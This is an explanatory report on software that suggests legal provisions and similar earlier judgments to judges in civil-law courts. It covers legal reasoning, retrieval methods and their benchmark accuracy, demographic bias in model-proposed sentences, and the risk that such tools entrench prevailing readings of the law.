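# AI that suggests legal provisions and earlier cases to judges in civil-law courts: consistency, transparency and judicial discretion

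## Judging under a legal code, and what the software suggests

Courts in a growing number of countries give judges software that suggests which articles of law apply to a case, finds similar earlier judgments, warns when a draft ruling looks out of line, or writes part of the ruling. Much of this has happened in civil-law countries, where legislatures set down most of the law in codes and statutes and judges apply those texts. About 150 countries have such a system, including Germany, France, China, South Korea and Brazil. In common-law countries such as England and the United States, judges made much of the law through their rulings, which bind later courts. "Civil" here refers to the legal tradition, not the type of dispute, so a civil-law court tries thefts as well as rent disputes.

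Apart from saving time, the main promised benefit of the software is consistency, meaning that similar cases receive similar outcomes and reasons. Critics fear that it will entrench existing interpretations of the law, or that neither judges nor parties will be able to tell why a case was decided as it was. Lawmakers have started to respond, in the European Union with the AI Act of 2024. But the effect of these tools depends first on how judges work without them.

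### From facts to judgment

The core of a judge's work under a legal code is what lawyers call subsumption, which means determining whether the facts of a case meet the conditions of a legal rule. *BenGER* (Nagl, Mayrhofer and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark that tests AI systems on German law exams, breaks subsumption into four steps. The lawyer names the rule to examine, defines each of its conditions, compares the facts with each condition, and states the result. German law schools drill their students in a particular written form of this, but the underlying reasoning is common to civil-law systems.

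Suppose a cyclist reading her phone rides into a pedestrian and breaks his wrist. Under section 823(1) of the *German Civil Code (BGB)*, anyone who intentionally or negligently, and unlawfully, harms another person's life, body, health, freedom, property or other rights must pay for the resulting damage. The judge checks each of these conditions. A broken wrist is an injury to the body, and the cyclist caused it. Nothing justified it, as self-defence might have. She was negligent because reading a phone while riding falls short of the care that traffic demands. The pedestrian's medical bills and lost wages are damage. Since every condition is met, the legal consequence is that she owes compensation. If any condition had not been met, the claim under section 823(1) would have failed, and the judge would have considered any other provision that might entitle the pedestrian to compensation.

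Real cases are rarely this tidy. The cyclist may say that the pedestrian stepped out without looking, and there may be no witness. The judge must still decide the case. Rules on the burden of proof settle which side bears the consequences when a fact remains unproven (Linna and Linna, 2025, *Challenges for Generative AI in Legal Reasoning*). The legal provision also determines which facts matter, and evidence that emerges at the hearing can make a different provision relevant.

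The court is responsible for finding the applicable provision. Under the old maxim *iura novit curia* ("the court knows the law"), the parties don't have to plead or prove the applicable law, so if the judge overlooks an article, the mistake is the judge's even if neither lawyer mentioned it. The judge must also use the right version of the article, normally the one in force when the events took place. This work is tedious and error-prone, so a judge might understandably want help with it.

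Section 313 of the German Code of Civil Procedure, reproduced in a University of Maribor guide to German judgments, also requires a judgment to include reasons. These let the losing party decide whether to appeal, and let the higher court and the public check the result. Nagl and colleagues note that judges state the result first and then justify it, the reverse of the order in the student's exercise. Readers therefore cannot tell from the reasons where the judge began or what help the judge had.

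### Earlier judgments, and the judge's room to choose

A German judge is formally free to depart even from the Federal Court of Justice, the country's highest court for civil and criminal cases. In practice, lower courts usually follow it, according to GrafLegal's *Guide to German Civil Litigation*. Linna and Linna describe the same pattern across continental Europe: no formal rule makes precedent binding, but a consistent line of superior court decisions, known as *jurisprudence constante*, is highly persuasive. Such a line gets its weight from repetition, whereas a single decision can be enough to bind later courts in a common-law system.

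Judges follow earlier rulings for practical reasons. Judges read the same code differently, so consulting past rulings adds some certainty, and it spares a judge from starting each case from scratch, as Sixth Tone's *Ordering the Courts* (2020) points out. A judge who ignores the higher court's reading of the code also risks being reversed on appeal.

Some codified systems have moved further towards precedent. According to *Courting AI* (Belli, Nunes and colleagues, 2026), Brazil's 2015 Code of Civil Procedure made several kinds of decision binding. Chinese judges have been required since 2020 to search for similar cases in certain circumstances, but officially those cases are still not a source of law. *Similar Case Retrieving* (China Justice Observer, 2021) likens them to worked examples that accompany a statute. It also quotes Liu Shude, a judge of the Supreme People's Court, who concedes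 that similar cases may constrain judges in practice, although they are not legally binding. The only cases that judges are supposed to follow are "guiding cases", which the Supreme People's Court selects and summarises itself.

Judicial discretion is the room that the law leaves a judge to choose among lawful outcomes or readings. Legislators create some of it deliberately by writing words such as "reasonable" or "fair" into statutes, because they cannot foresee every case and want the courts to fill in the rest. Section 242 of the German Civil Code, for example, requires a debtor to perform as good faith demands, with regard to customary practice, but does not define good faith. Suppose a landlord has accepted late rent for years without complaint and then gives notice over one late payment. No definition settles in advance whether the landlord is acting in good faith, so the judge has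 to weigh the circumstances. Linna and Linna argue that better document search cannot enable a machine to settle such questions either, because reference material does not exist for every context in which such a term comes up.

Sentencing ranges give judges discretion within set limits. For theft, the German Criminal Code provides for a fine or up to five years in prison, as Lewik's *Theft (Section 242, German Criminal Code)* records. Two judges could lawfully give the same repeat thief different sentences, such as eight months and fourteen months.

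When provisions overlap, a special law normally displaces a general one, so a consumer protection act prevails over a general trade act if the buyer is a consumer. Whether the buyer is a consumer is usually a question with a right answer. But legislators often have the special law borrow parts of the general one "where applicable", and the judge then partly decides which parts apply.

### Four things the software does

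Provision-suggestion software names the articles of law it rates as applicable to the facts. South Korea's Supreme Court opened a pilot of such a system in February 2026. *AI to Assist Judges"... Court Pilots AI Trial Support System* (Choi, 2026) reports that a judge types in a question, and the system identifies the legal issues, searches the court's own collection and returns a summary with the statutes and precedents behind it. The Korean courts also plan a model, due by 2028, that would show judges the criminal provisions in force at the time of the act, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Summary of Case Issues... Court Develops 'Trial Support AI'*.

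Similar-case retrieval finds and ranks earlier judgments that resemble the case at hand. Since December 2023, Kazakhstan has operated a system that searches rulings by context as well as keyword, so that judges can see how other courts decided similar cases and what happened to those decisions on appeal. A paper on the Kazakh courts, available on the website of Hungary's supreme court, the Kúria, presents the system as a way to keep judicial practice consistent.

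A deviation warning is an alert that a judgment differs markedly from earlier ones in similar cases. The Diplomat (2019) described Chinese courts testing an "abnormal judgment warning", mainly for criminal sentences. The alert went to the judge's superiors, who could then open a review of the judge. The University of Cologne's *Algorithmic Control and Judicial Conformity* (2026), which draws on fieldwork in China, describes alerts that appear when a draft diverges from prior rulings or administrative guidelines, and some platforms that also propose a "correction". An alert serves as advice if only the judge sees it, but becomes a means of supervision if it goes to the judge's superior.

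The newest function is drafting reasons, which depends on large language models, AI systems trained on vast amounts of text that can answer questions and write prose. Courts in the Chinese city of Shenzhen have used one since June 2024. Liu Zhuang, a law professor at the University of Hong Kong who has studied the system from its early stages, described the routine in Yicai's *AI参与深圳超60万件案件审理，司法公正如何保障？* (2026). The judge reaches a provisional decision, the model drafts reasons for it, and the judge revises the draft. The model uses retrieval-augmented generation, in which a search first fetches documents, here from a legal database, and the model then writes from them.

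### Three meanings of consistency

Chinese court officials have openly explained why they want such tools. *中国法院信息化发展报告(No.1·2017)(英文版)*, a report on the digitisation of China's courts, argues that because one judge can know only a limited number of cases, judges across a large country will struggle to give the same judgment in similar cases unless something alerts them when their judgments diverge.

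Inconsistency is not limited to China. Nagl and colleagues cite a German study in which Hufeld had 23 graders mark the same 15 beginner-level law exams. On a scale from 0 to 18, the highest and lowest marks for the same answer differed by an average of 6.47 points, and only 42 percent of marks fell within one point of that answer's mean. Grading exams differs from judging, and no appeal court reviews a grader's marks, but these graders were trained and applied the same method to identical texts.

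The graders lacked consistency between deciders, which in a court means that different judges treat like cases alike. A judge can be consistent over time, deciding this year as she decided last year, and still be out of step with all her colleagues. Software does not automatically improve consistency over time. Linna and Linna note that different models give different answers to the same prompt, and the Shenzhen courts have upgraded their model several times since its launch, so two identical cases a year apart could get different suggestions.

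Then there is consistency with the law as correctly read. It is the one that matters most to a party with a good claim, and agreement between judges does not guarantee it. Suppose that a statute, correctly read, gives tenants three months to contest a rent increase, and that ten judges decide ten identical cases:

- Without a tool, seven judges apply three months and three judges apply one month.
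- With a tool that wrongly suggests one month, all ten judges apply one month.

The chance that two of these judges, picked at random, agree rises from 53 percent to 100 percent, but the share of correct judgments falls from 70 percent to zero. Measuring only agreement would therefore make the tool look successful.

The example assumes the worst about the tool. If its suggestions come from courts that are usually right, agreement and correctness will tend to rise together. China Justice Observer defends the search duty in roughly this way, arguing that higher courts are more likely to decide correctly, so lower courts do well to look at their rulings. The defence is reasonable, but it depends on the quality of what the software retrieves. And where the law leaves discretion, there may be no single correct answer. The eight-month and fourteen-month sentences for the same thief are inconsistent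 with each other, but both are consistent with the law.

### Two kinds of opacity, and two ways a suggestion can mislead

A judge may be unable to see why a tool suggested what it did. The Korean pilot shows its sources, so the judge can check that an article exists and fits the facts. It is harder to find out why the system ranked that article above another, or what it left out. In the Chinese systems, according to the University of Cologne post, internal court authorities often define what counts as a "similar case", rather than the law. Small changes in the wording of a question can also lead a language model to give very different answers.

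The parties may not know that a tool played any part. A judgment in the usual result-first form can read the same whether the judge found the provision in a commentary or took it from the software. Sixth Tone describes Chinese judges as citing guiding cases, if rarely, so Liu's statement to Yicai that past cases may not appear in the reasons of a judgment at all seems too broad. But where the reasons do omit them, a case that the software retrieved can influence the outcome without the losing side being able to see it and challenge it. Linna and Linna argue that when an AI output supports a judicial decision, the parties should be able to contest the prompt and the choice of model, much as they would contest an expert's choice of instrument, but parties can do this only if they know the tool was used.

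These two kinds of opacity call for different remedies. A court could announce that it uses a model nobody there can explain, and a judge could use a keyword search she fully understands without ever disclosing it.

Even a judge who knows where a suggestion came from may give it too much weight. Anchoring is the influence of the first number or answer a person sees on their later judgment. A judge who would have sentenced a thief to eight months sees "14 months" on the screen, thinks the case through carefully, and settles on 11. Automation bias is accepting a machine's output without the usual checking. In The Korea Times' *AI expected to streamline dockets, reduce backlogs in Korean courts*, Lee Ho-sun, a law professor at Kookmin University in Seoul, said that judges might verify the output at first but come to depend on it "without adequate cross-checking". An instruction to check every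 suggestion is aimed at automation bias, but it may do little about anchoring, because the anchored judge has already checked.

Both could arise at Brazil's Supreme Court. Its Victor system, in use since 2018, suggests to clerks which of 27 common legal themes an appeal belongs to. Belli and colleagues observe that such tools turn an open question (which legal issue, if any, does this appeal depend on?) into a simpler one (does it depend on issue X?). They think people do this simpler task well, and it clearly saves time. But the clerk now sees an answer before forming one, and a reported accuracy of 95 percent gives a busy person little reason to keep looking. Belli and colleagues are more worried about MARIA, a later tool at the same court that uses a language model to draft summaries and initial analyses. They list automation bias among its risks, even when a person supervises the work.

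In the Shenzhen routine, the judge decides before the model writes, which ought to weaken the model's influence on the outcome. Liu worries that a model supplying well-organised arguments for the judge's first view may reinforce a mistake the judge would have noticed while writing the reasons alone. Liu calls this effect, which is nearly the reverse of anchoring, an "echo" of bias and says there is not yet enough evidence to confirm it.

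## How the software chooses provisions and earlier cases, and how often it is right

To suggest a provision, software has to select a few articles from hundreds or even tens of thousands, based on a description of the facts. Developers use several methods to do this, and many systems combine two or three. The methods differ in how often they find the right article and in how much of the search a judge can check.

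### A used car with a hidden accident

Suppose a man sells his used car to a neighbour for €10,000 and hides from her that it has been in a serious accident. The contract does not exclude his liability for defects. The *German Civil Code* gives the buyer three possible claims, with different remedies and time limits.

| Provision | What the buyer can get | Time limit |
|---|---|---|
| Section 123 (deceit) | Avoidance of the contract: the car goes back to the seller and the money to the buyer | One year from discovering the deceit, and at most ten years from the contract |
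| Section 437 (defects) | Repair or replacement, withdrawal from the contract, a lower price, or damages | Normally two years from delivery; after fraudulent concealment, three years from the end of the year in which the buyer learned of the defect |
| Section 826 (tort) | Damages that put the buyer where she would have been without the deceit | Three years from the end of the year in which she learned of the deceit |

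Section 823(1), which protected the pedestrian with the broken wrist, does not help here because the buyer has lost only money.

Suppose that an expert's answer key contains these three sections and omits the many others that only fill in details. The tool returns sections 123, 826, 444, 524 and 536d. The last three mention the fraudulent concealment of a defect, but they are wrong for this case. Section 444 deals with clauses that exclude a seller's liability, and this contract has none. Section 524 covers gifts, and section 536d covers rented property.

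Precision is the share of returned articles that are right, here two out of five, or 0.40. Recall is the share of right articles that the tool returned, here two out of three, or 0.67. Many tests combine them in a score called F2, which gives more weight to recall:

F2 = (5 × precision × recall) ÷ (4 × precision + recall) = (5 × 0.40 × 0.67) ÷ (4 × 0.40 + 0.67) ≈ 0.59

The extra weight on finding relevant articles suits a court because a judge can dismiss an irrelevant one, such as the article on gifts, in seconds, but nothing in the list alerts her to a relevant one that is missing.

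The missing provision is section 437. Suppose the buyer took delivery in January 2025, learned of the accident in March 2025 and sues in June 2026. She wants to keep the car and recover some of the price. It is too late to avoid the contract, which would have meant returning the car anyway, so that leaves a claim in tort. The car was worth €8,000 in its true condition, so she overpaid by €2,000 and can claim that amount.

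Section 437 brings in the rules on defects. The neighbour's price was a good one, so the car would have been worth €12,000 without the accident. The accident took a third off that value, so these rules let the buyer reduce the price by a third, which gives her €3,333. If she claims damages under them instead, she could get the full €4,000 difference in value.

The missing section matters even more if she cannot prove that the seller knew about the accident, because sections 123 and 826 both depend on his dishonesty and a price reduction does not. She would have until January 2027 to claim the reduction.

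Any German judge would think of section 437 unprompted, because it is one of the best-known rules in sales law. But the software can leave less familiar provisions off its list in the same way, and a judge might miss those.

### Matching words

The oldest method still in wide use is BM25, a formula that ranks texts by the words they share with a query. Each word in the query earns an article some points, and the article's score is the total:

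points for one word = rarity × f × (k + 1) ÷ (f + k × L)

Here f is the number of times the word occurs in the article, and L is above 1 for articles longer than average and below 1 for shorter ones. Because of the constant k, often set at 1.2, each further occurrence adds less than the one before. In an article of average length, one occurrence multiplies the rarity value by 1, two occurrences by about 1.4, and ten by less than 2.

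A word's rarity has the most effect on the ranking. In a code of 725 articles, a word that occurs in five of them counts about five and a half times as much as a word that occurs in 300. This explains the three wrong suggestions in the car case. Few sections of the German code mention fraudulent concealment, so the software ranks those that do near the top, whether they concern cars, gifts or flats. Section 437, which LawEuro's *Division 8. Particular types of obligations* reproduces in English, mentions neither fraud nor concealment.

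The method needs some adjustment for languages without spaces between words. Alshehri, Bencomo and Atapour-Abarghouei (2026), in *Cross-Architecture LLM Ensembles*, split the Japanese Civil Code into overlapping pairs of characters and matched those. This avoided the need for word-splitting software, which can cut legal terms in the wrong place.

A judge can see exactly why BM25 returned a provision, such as the article on gifts, because the screen can highlight the matching words and show how much each contributed to the score. But the highlighting doesn't show relevant articles that BM25 missed because they use different words.

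### Comparing meanings

Text embeddings address that weakness. An embedding is a long list of numbers that a language model calculates from a passage. Passages with related meanings get lists that point in similar directions, and the software ranks articles by how closely their direction matches the query's. A complaint that "he never told me about the crash" can then match a section on defective goods even if the two share no important words.

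Embeddings make it harder for a judge to see why the software suggests a provision. She may see that one article scored 0.81 and another 0.78, but the individual numbers in the embeddings behind those scores have no legal meaning that she could check.

Matching texts by meaning can also lead software to the wrong provision. *LEGO* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a Chinese exam question full of words about transport. Those words draw similarity-based systems towards article 832 of China's Civil Code, on the liability of carriers, and so towards answering that the transport company must pay. But the deciding provision is article 465, which has little to do with transport. Under this article, a contract generally binds only its parties, and the person seeking compensation has no contract with the transport company.

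### Following the links between articles

Codes contain some of the missing connections, because articles often cite each other by number. When BM25 retrieved an article that cited another, Alshehri and colleagues added the second article to the list of candidates. This usually expanded the list from ten to between 11 and 17. A judge can check such a link just by reading the first article.

In the car case, following references would work well from section 437, which refers to ten other sections, including the one on price reduction. But none of the five sections that the tool returned cites section 437 by number, so the technique would not have corrected the result.

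Chen and colleagues had legal experts map the links between articles that the legislature left unstated, such as when one rule is an exception to another. The work took seven months and covered 1,211 of the 1,260 articles in China's Civil Code. Their software then builds its list one article at a time, favouring articles on legal issues the list does not yet address and marking down those that repeat an issue. With such a map, a system that had already listed section 123 would be more likely to add a defects rule than a fourth provision on concealment. A judge could also inspect the map, though she would be relying on the experts' view of how the articles fit together.

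### A second reading by a language model

Embedding search is fast because the software calculates the numbers for each article before it receives the case. A reranker is slower and works on a shortlist. Typically, a language model processes the query together with one candidate at a time and scores how well they fit. Because it processes them together, it can detect that the facts describe a sale and rank the sections on gifts and rented flats lower.

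Ngo, Le and colleagues (*NOWJ@COLIEE 2026*, 2026) used a variant of this on the Japanese Civil Code. They took the 20 articles whose embeddings were closest to the question's and reordered them by the "attention" (internal weight) a language model gave each one while processing the question.

*Generative Chinese Statute Retrieval* (Tu, Su and colleagues, 2026) points out that a reranker can only reorder what the first search found. It would not have brought back section 437. A system can also prompt the model to explain its ranking, and the explanation may help a judge assess the article. But the explanation is newly generated text and may not describe what produced the score.

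### Writing the article's name directly

Tu and colleagues trained a model to read a question and write out the identifier of the right article without a search step. Each identifier is a descriptive label instead of a bare number. The label for article 1202 of China's Civil Code, on defective products, starts with "civil and commercial law", narrows to the Civil Code and to producers, and ends with a short summary of the rule.

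The model learned these labels from the text of each article, ten invented lay questions per article, and real questions. Unlike an ordinary chatbot, it can output only labels from a list of valid ones, so it cannot suggest an article that does not exist.

The labels show a judge which area of law the model has chosen, but not which facts led to that choice. When the law changes, a search index only needs the new text, whereas a model trained on the old text needs retraining. Germany rewrote section 434, its definition of a defect in sales law, with effect from 2022, although Tu and colleagues describe statutes as relatively static.

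### Finding similar cases through the articles they cite

All of these ways of comparing texts can also find earlier judgments. But someone first has to decide what makes two cases similar. Liu, Wu and Yu (2025), in *Labeling Case Similarity based on Co-Citation of Legal Articles in Judgment Documents*, use the articles that the judgments cite. Their basic measure is:

similarity = 2 × number of shared articles ÷ (articles cited in the first case + articles cited in the second)

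In one example, two labour cases cite four articles each and share two, so their similarity is (2 × 2) ÷ (4 + 4) = 0.5. Each case cites two articles from the Labor Standards Law and two from the Teachers' Act. If an expert decides that the exact articles of the Teachers' Act do not matter and counts that act as a single item, the similarity of the same two cases rises to two thirds. Choosing what to count is therefore partly a legal judgment, made before any judge uses the system.

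A new case has no judgment, so it has no citations to compare with those in earlier cases. Liu and colleagues used judgments from Taiwanese district courts and had a language model list the points in dispute. They then trained a second system to predict from those points which earlier cases cited articles similar to those the new judgment would cite. For 30 test cases, about 71 percent of the top five recommendations and 77 percent of the top 30 counted as similar. Picking at random would have scored 30 to 40 percent, because the researchers chose test cases with many similar cases in the pool.

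A judge can easily inspect the shared articles, but two judgments can cite identical provisions and reach opposite results. The measure can also reinforce an oversight. Suppose a court applies it to a draft judgment on the used car that cites sections 123 and 826. An earlier judgment that cites only those two sections scores 1.0, and one that also cites section 437, on defects, scores 0.8. A judge who forgot the defects rules would first see earlier judgments that also left them out.

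### Rules written by hand

The most transparent method uses formal rules instead of learned similarity. People translate the law into these rules, the user enters the facts in a form, and the software works out which rules apply. *A decision-support system applied to Law* (Bouche-Pillon, Zarate and colleagues, 2026) describes a system of this kind, built to check whether police forces may share data under European Union law. When the system reaches a conclusion, it also returns the legal provisions behind the rules it applied. Those provisions are the basis for the result, whereas a language model may add a citation after producing its answer.

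The system also reports when it has no answer. If no rule applies, it identifies the missing fact most likely to settle the matter and requests it. If rules contradict each other, it records the conflict for an expert, because the most likely cause is a badly encoded rule or an omitted exception.

In the used-car example, a judge could see that section 437 depends on a sale and a defect, and that section 123 depends on deceit. But somebody has to write and maintain these rules for the whole code. Somebody also has to decide whether the facts amount to deceit before entering them in the form, and the parties may be disputing exactly that. Bouche-Pillon and colleagues deliberately tested their approach in a narrow field. Open terms such as "good faith" would be much harder to encode.

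### Near-perfect answers on Japanese exam questions

The most comparable tests come from COLIEE, an annual competition in legal search and reasoning. In one of its 2026 tasks, systems received 82 statements from the Japanese bar exam. For each statement, they had to decide whether the Civil Code supported it and name the relevant articles from a set of 725. Guessing would get about half of the yes-or-no decisions right.

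Ngo and colleagues won with 78 correct decisions, or 95.1 percent. Their system found every relevant article, for a recall of 1.00, but its F2 score was only 0.22 because it also returned too many irrelevant ones. With perfect recall, that score implies a precision of around 0.05, or roughly one relevant article in 18. A rival team, JNLP, made 74 correct decisions, also with perfect recall, but its F2 score of 0.78 implies that about two in five of the articles it returned were relevant. A judge who has to read the list might well prefer JNLP's system.

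Ngo and colleagues credit reranking for their win because their runs without it got 73 statements right. But those runs also used a different language model to make the decisions, so the difference in scores could come from the reranking, the model, or both.

Alshehri and colleagues offer better evidence on where the errors arise. Most of their system's errors came from misreading the relevant articles rather than failing to find them. The search found between 94 and 98 percent of those articles, but their best official entry decided only 65 statements correctly. It gave "yes" as the answer to 51 statements, when the correct answer was "yes" for 41. After the competition, they kept the same search results but used a larger model with a more structured prompt, and got 75 right.

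A smaller specialised model shows the same problem. *XLaw-JP-27B* (2026) reports the model's results on 511 Civil Code statements from earlier COLIEE exams. The model judged 64.8 percent correctly from memory, 79.5 percent with search, and 80.6 percent when given the right article. Search was therefore almost as useful as supplying the right article, but even with that article the model misjudged about one statement in five.

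Large models do better. In a separate COLIEE task that supplied the right articles, Alshehri and colleagues had nine models vote on 82 bar exam statements and got 79 right. But these statements are short and usually stay close to the wording of a rule, while a case file contains pages of disputed facts, and nobody has marked which ones matter.

### Harder questions in China, Saudi Arabia and Germany

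Scores fall when the wording of the question is less like that of the code. Tu and colleagues tested their system on STARD, a set of 1,543 questions from members of the Chinese public, with 55,348 articles to choose from. They counted a success when the system placed a correct article among its first suggestions.

| Method | Success within 3 suggestions | Success within 20 suggestions |
|---|---|---|
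| BM25 | 31.9% | 34.3% |
| General-purpose embeddings (BGE) | 41.1% | 44.3% |
| Embeddings trained on STARD | 46.8% | 50.7% |
| Writing the identifier directly | 52.2% | 54.7% |

Even the best method failed on nearly half of the questions. Offering 20 suggestions instead of three barely helped, so when the right article was missing from the first three, it was usually missing from the first 20 too. Judges would phrase their queries more precisely than the public does, so they would probably get better results.

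Sprick reports in *AI for China's Courts* that models tested on LawBench, an older Chinese benchmark, predicted sentences remarkably well but did much worse when they had to cite specific articles. Those models are now obsolete. In a 2026 test of a related German task, giving the text of a provision from its number, Claude Opus 5 scored 90 out of 100 for the provisions that German courts cite most. Weaker models in the same test scored around 10. The best models can now reproduce the most-cited provisions almost word for word, but choosing the ones a case needs remains a problem.

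Abu Shairah, AlHarbi and colleagues (2025), in *ALARB*, tested that step with 13,344 cases from Saudi commercial courts. Saudi law is based on Islamic law, but these courts also apply written statutes. The researchers first tried to find the applicable articles by comparing embeddings of the facts with those of the statutes. This worked so poorly that they switched to multiple-choice questions. Each gave the facts and four articles, one of which the court had cited.

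GPT-4o chose the right article from four options 90.4 percent of the time when the three wrong ones came at random from the same statute. When the wrong ones were the articles closest in meaning to the right one, the best score was 77.3 percent, by GPT-4.1. Newer models have overtaken both. A real search is also harder than choosing from four options, because the right article may not be among the candidates.

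The test mostly covers three statutes, on the commercial courts, evidence and procedure, which account for about 94 percent of the citations in the dataset. A model could do well by recognising when a court discusses jurisdiction or proof, and still perform poorly on company law or bankruptcy.

In the most demanding of these tests, Zubaer, Wendlinger and colleagues (2026), in *GPBAM*, had 32 models write complete legal opinions on 81 German practice cases in public law, written at the level of the state exam. The facts of a case mention four provisions on average, and the expert solution cites 52, so a model has to find most of the law itself.

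Claude Opus 5 scored 76 out of 100, Gemini 3.7 Flash 67 and the next best model 44. The median was 30. On average, the models cited 14.5 provisions per case. Most of these also appeared in the expert solution (precision 0.56), but the models left out about five in every six of the provisions the solution contained (recall 0.16). For a judge, this is worse than a list with some irrelevant articles on it, because the citations she checks will often be right and she can't tell from them how much is missing.

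Zubaer and colleagues then tried to raise the scores of seven of the models by giving them provisions. Their best search, which supplied 50 passages per case, found only 24 percent of the provisions in the expert solutions. No model gained more than 4.1 points with any search method. When they supplied nearly all of the provisions cited in the expert solution, which no real tool could do, scores rose by only two to six points, and no model cited even half of those provisions. As in Japan, applying the law was a bigger obstacle than finding it.

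A search restricted to federal law could not find nearly 39 percent of the cited provisions, because they were state law, mostly Bavarian. A court should check which laws the collection includes before it considers the embeddings.

Three language models graded the opinions, with no human grades to check them against. Their rankings of the tested models were very similar. Claude Opus 5 regraded 21 of the opinions and produced largely the same ranking, but it marked down invented provisions and reversed results more heavily, so the higher scores may be inflated.

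### The same case with different details

A model that answers correctly on one version of a case may answer differently on another. In *LLMs on Trial*, Hu, Xue and colleagues (2025) took 1,100 Chinese criminal judgments and changed one detail at a time, such as the defendant's sex, the judge's age, or whether the court broadcast the trial online. They excluded some crimes where the detail could matter legally, such as occupation in a bribery case. They then asked 16 language models to propose prison sentences for the resulting 177,100 versions.

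Changing a detail of a case often changed the sentence a model gave, even with settings chosen to minimise randomness. Hu and colleagues give two figures for the average share of judgments affected, over 15 percent and around 18 percent. Some of these changes are noise, since a model can answer identical prompts differently. So they also tested whether the changes went consistently in one direction, and found significant bias in 14 of 15 models. Where a defendant's sex or household registration made a difference, women generally got shorter sentences and people registered in rural areas tended to get longer ones. Earlier research had found both patterns among human judges.

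Some of the details are more relevant than they look. The level of the court and the restrictions placed on the defendant before trial had some of the strongest effects. In China, higher courts handle more serious cases, so a model may have treated the court's level as a clue to the seriousness of the crime. A judge who already has the facts should not infer seriousness from the court's level, but doing so is different from prejudice against a group.

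Models that predicted sentence lengths closer to the real ones also showed more bias. Hu and colleagues suggest that the models learned both the accuracy and the bias from the same judgments. Neither newer nor larger models were less biased, but most of the models tested were small or medium-sized and did not reason step by step before answering, so today's strongest models could behave differently. The experiment tested sentence lengths, so it does not show how often an irrelevant detail changes the articles a tool suggests.

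Other tests have found that results vary with how people set up a system. When Abu Shairah and colleagues had the model Gemma 3 reason about Saudi cases in English instead of Arabic, its share of fully correct verdicts rose from about 30 to 39 percent, though they tested only 100 cases in English. In the German test, supplying the right provisions raised the score of the model gpt-oss-120b by 5.9 points, but shuffling them or mixing in irrelevant ones cut that gain to between 2.0 and 3.5 points. In COLIEE, Ngo and colleagues used a prompt with strict logical steps that had scored 90 percent on the 2020 exam, but it scored 50 percent on the 2026 exam, no better than guessing. A court that tests a tool only once, before buying it, could easily miss failures like these.

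### When the answer key is what courts did

To score a tool, researchers need a list of right answers. Paying lawyers to write one is expensive, so many researchers use the citations in real judgments. ALARB defines the right article this way. *TUSI* (2026), which presents a benchmark of Persian legal questions, notes that many legal search datasets come from citation links between court decisions. Liu and colleagues defend using cited articles because the citations officially record what legal experts considered relevant. Their argument is fair, and most judgments probably do cite suitable provisions.

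But a citation shows only what the court relied on. Suppose the court in the used-car case overlooked the defects rules and cited sections 123 and 826. One tool suggests exactly those two sections, and another suggests all three. Their F2 scores depend on the answer key:

| Answer key | Tool suggesting 123 and 826 | Tool suggesting 123, 437 and 826 |
|---|---|---|
| What the court cited | 1.00 | 0.91 |
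| What the law provides | 0.71 | 1.00 |

When a tool is scored by how closely its suggestions match the court's citations, it scores higher for repeating a court's mistake than for correcting it. It can also lose points for a correct suggestion when the court made no mistake. For example, a judge who awards the buyer her money under section 437 has no need to discuss section 826, so a tool that correctly suggests section 826 would be marked down. Developers who use such scores to choose or train systems will favour those that agree with past practice, and judgments written with the help of those systems may later be used as training data.

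Some systems explicitly favour frequently cited cases. For a COLIEE task on Canadian judgments, which belong to a common-law system, Alshehri and colleagues gave their software a measure of how often other judgments had cited each case, reasoning that frequently cited cases are more likely to be cited again. This and two related measures improved the score slightly. But a judge using such a system may see a well-known case ranked above a better match that few courts have cited.

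Past decisions can also help find statutes. Zubaer and colleagues found that the doctrinal terms raised by their exam cases appear in only 0.39 percent of statute passages, but in 38.5 percent of court decisions. Their most successful search therefore used published summaries of court decisions, which list the provisions behind each ruling. Because this search followed the courts' vocabulary, it found more of the right provisions and is also likely to favour provisions that courts already connect with a problem.

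Exam-based tests such as COLIEE's Japanese tasks and GPBam avoid part of this difficulty, because their answers come from people trying to state what the law requires. But those people tend to teach the prevailing view, so a tool may still lose marks for an unusual but defensible reading. None of these benchmarks directly measures whether a tool would catch a provision that a court had missed. Researchers could test that with judgments that higher courts reversed for overlooking a provision, treating the higher court's answer as correct.

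## Arguments about uniformity, settled doctrine and the judge's freedom to decide

Software built on past judgments tends to suggest what courts have usually done. Supporters consider this its main merit because it promotes consistency. Critics answer that the usual reading of the law may be wrong and that judges may reasonably differ. Some scholars add that uniform rulings in China also help those who supervise judges.

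### The case for the tools

Suppose two tenants have identical fixed-term leases, and both want to leave early because they have found work in another city. The code allows this for an "important reason". One judge releases her tenant, while another judge in the same court makes the other tenant pay eight more months' rent. Both judges applied the same article to the same facts, so neither the tenants nor the law explains the difference. If a tool had shown both judges how other courts read the article, they would probably have been more likely to agree.

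Agreement among judges also helps people who never go to court. If judges nearly always release such tenants, most landlords will let them go without a lawsuit, and a tenant can accept the new job without taking a chance on which judge she would get.

A tool can also point out a provision that the judge has overlooked. This helps only if the judge does not treat the tool's list as complete, and it matters most when a party has no lawyer to raise the provision.

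*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026), an American paper about common-law courts, proposes using software to check decisions that judges have already made. A model would learn from earlier cases which facts led to which outcomes, then indicate whether a new decision fits the trend. The paper calls this "a kind of objective extrapolation of precedent". That overstates its objectivity, since somebody has to choose which cases and facts to compare. The check also shows only whether a decision is unusual, and an unusual decision may be correct.

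Software can also show how far courts diverge, which is normally hard to see because no two courts decide the same case. *The Judge Variable* (Zambrano, 2025) describes how Wang Yuzhong and colleagues measured this in China. They trained a separate model on each province's criminal judgments, gave all the models the same test cases, and measured how much the predicted sentences differed. They had first tested the measure on models trained on copies of one set of cases, with the sentences raised or lowered by known amounts, and it tracked those changes. When they applied it to the real judgments, they found significant differences between provinces.

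The strongest argument for the software may be that a supreme court could use its results to find questions that need an authoritative answer, without anyone suggesting an outcome to the judge in a pending case. Equal treatment and predictability, however, improve only if judges follow the suggestions, which is also how a reading of the law becomes entrenched.

### How a reading becomes entrenched

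In the lease example, a job in another city is an important reason under reading A but not under reading B. A tool built from published judgments lists the most common reading first, or the one that higher courts prefer. A busy judge sees several judgments supporting that reading and adopts it. Her judgment then enters the database and counts as further support, although she may never have weighed the question herself.

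Lawyers can make doctrine settle faster. A post on Verfassungsblog, a constitutional law forum, warns that statistical tools for litigators change how lawyers practise and eventually what the law is. If a lawyer's software predicts that one reading of a provision will probably lose, she may not argue it, and the judge won't hear the case for it.

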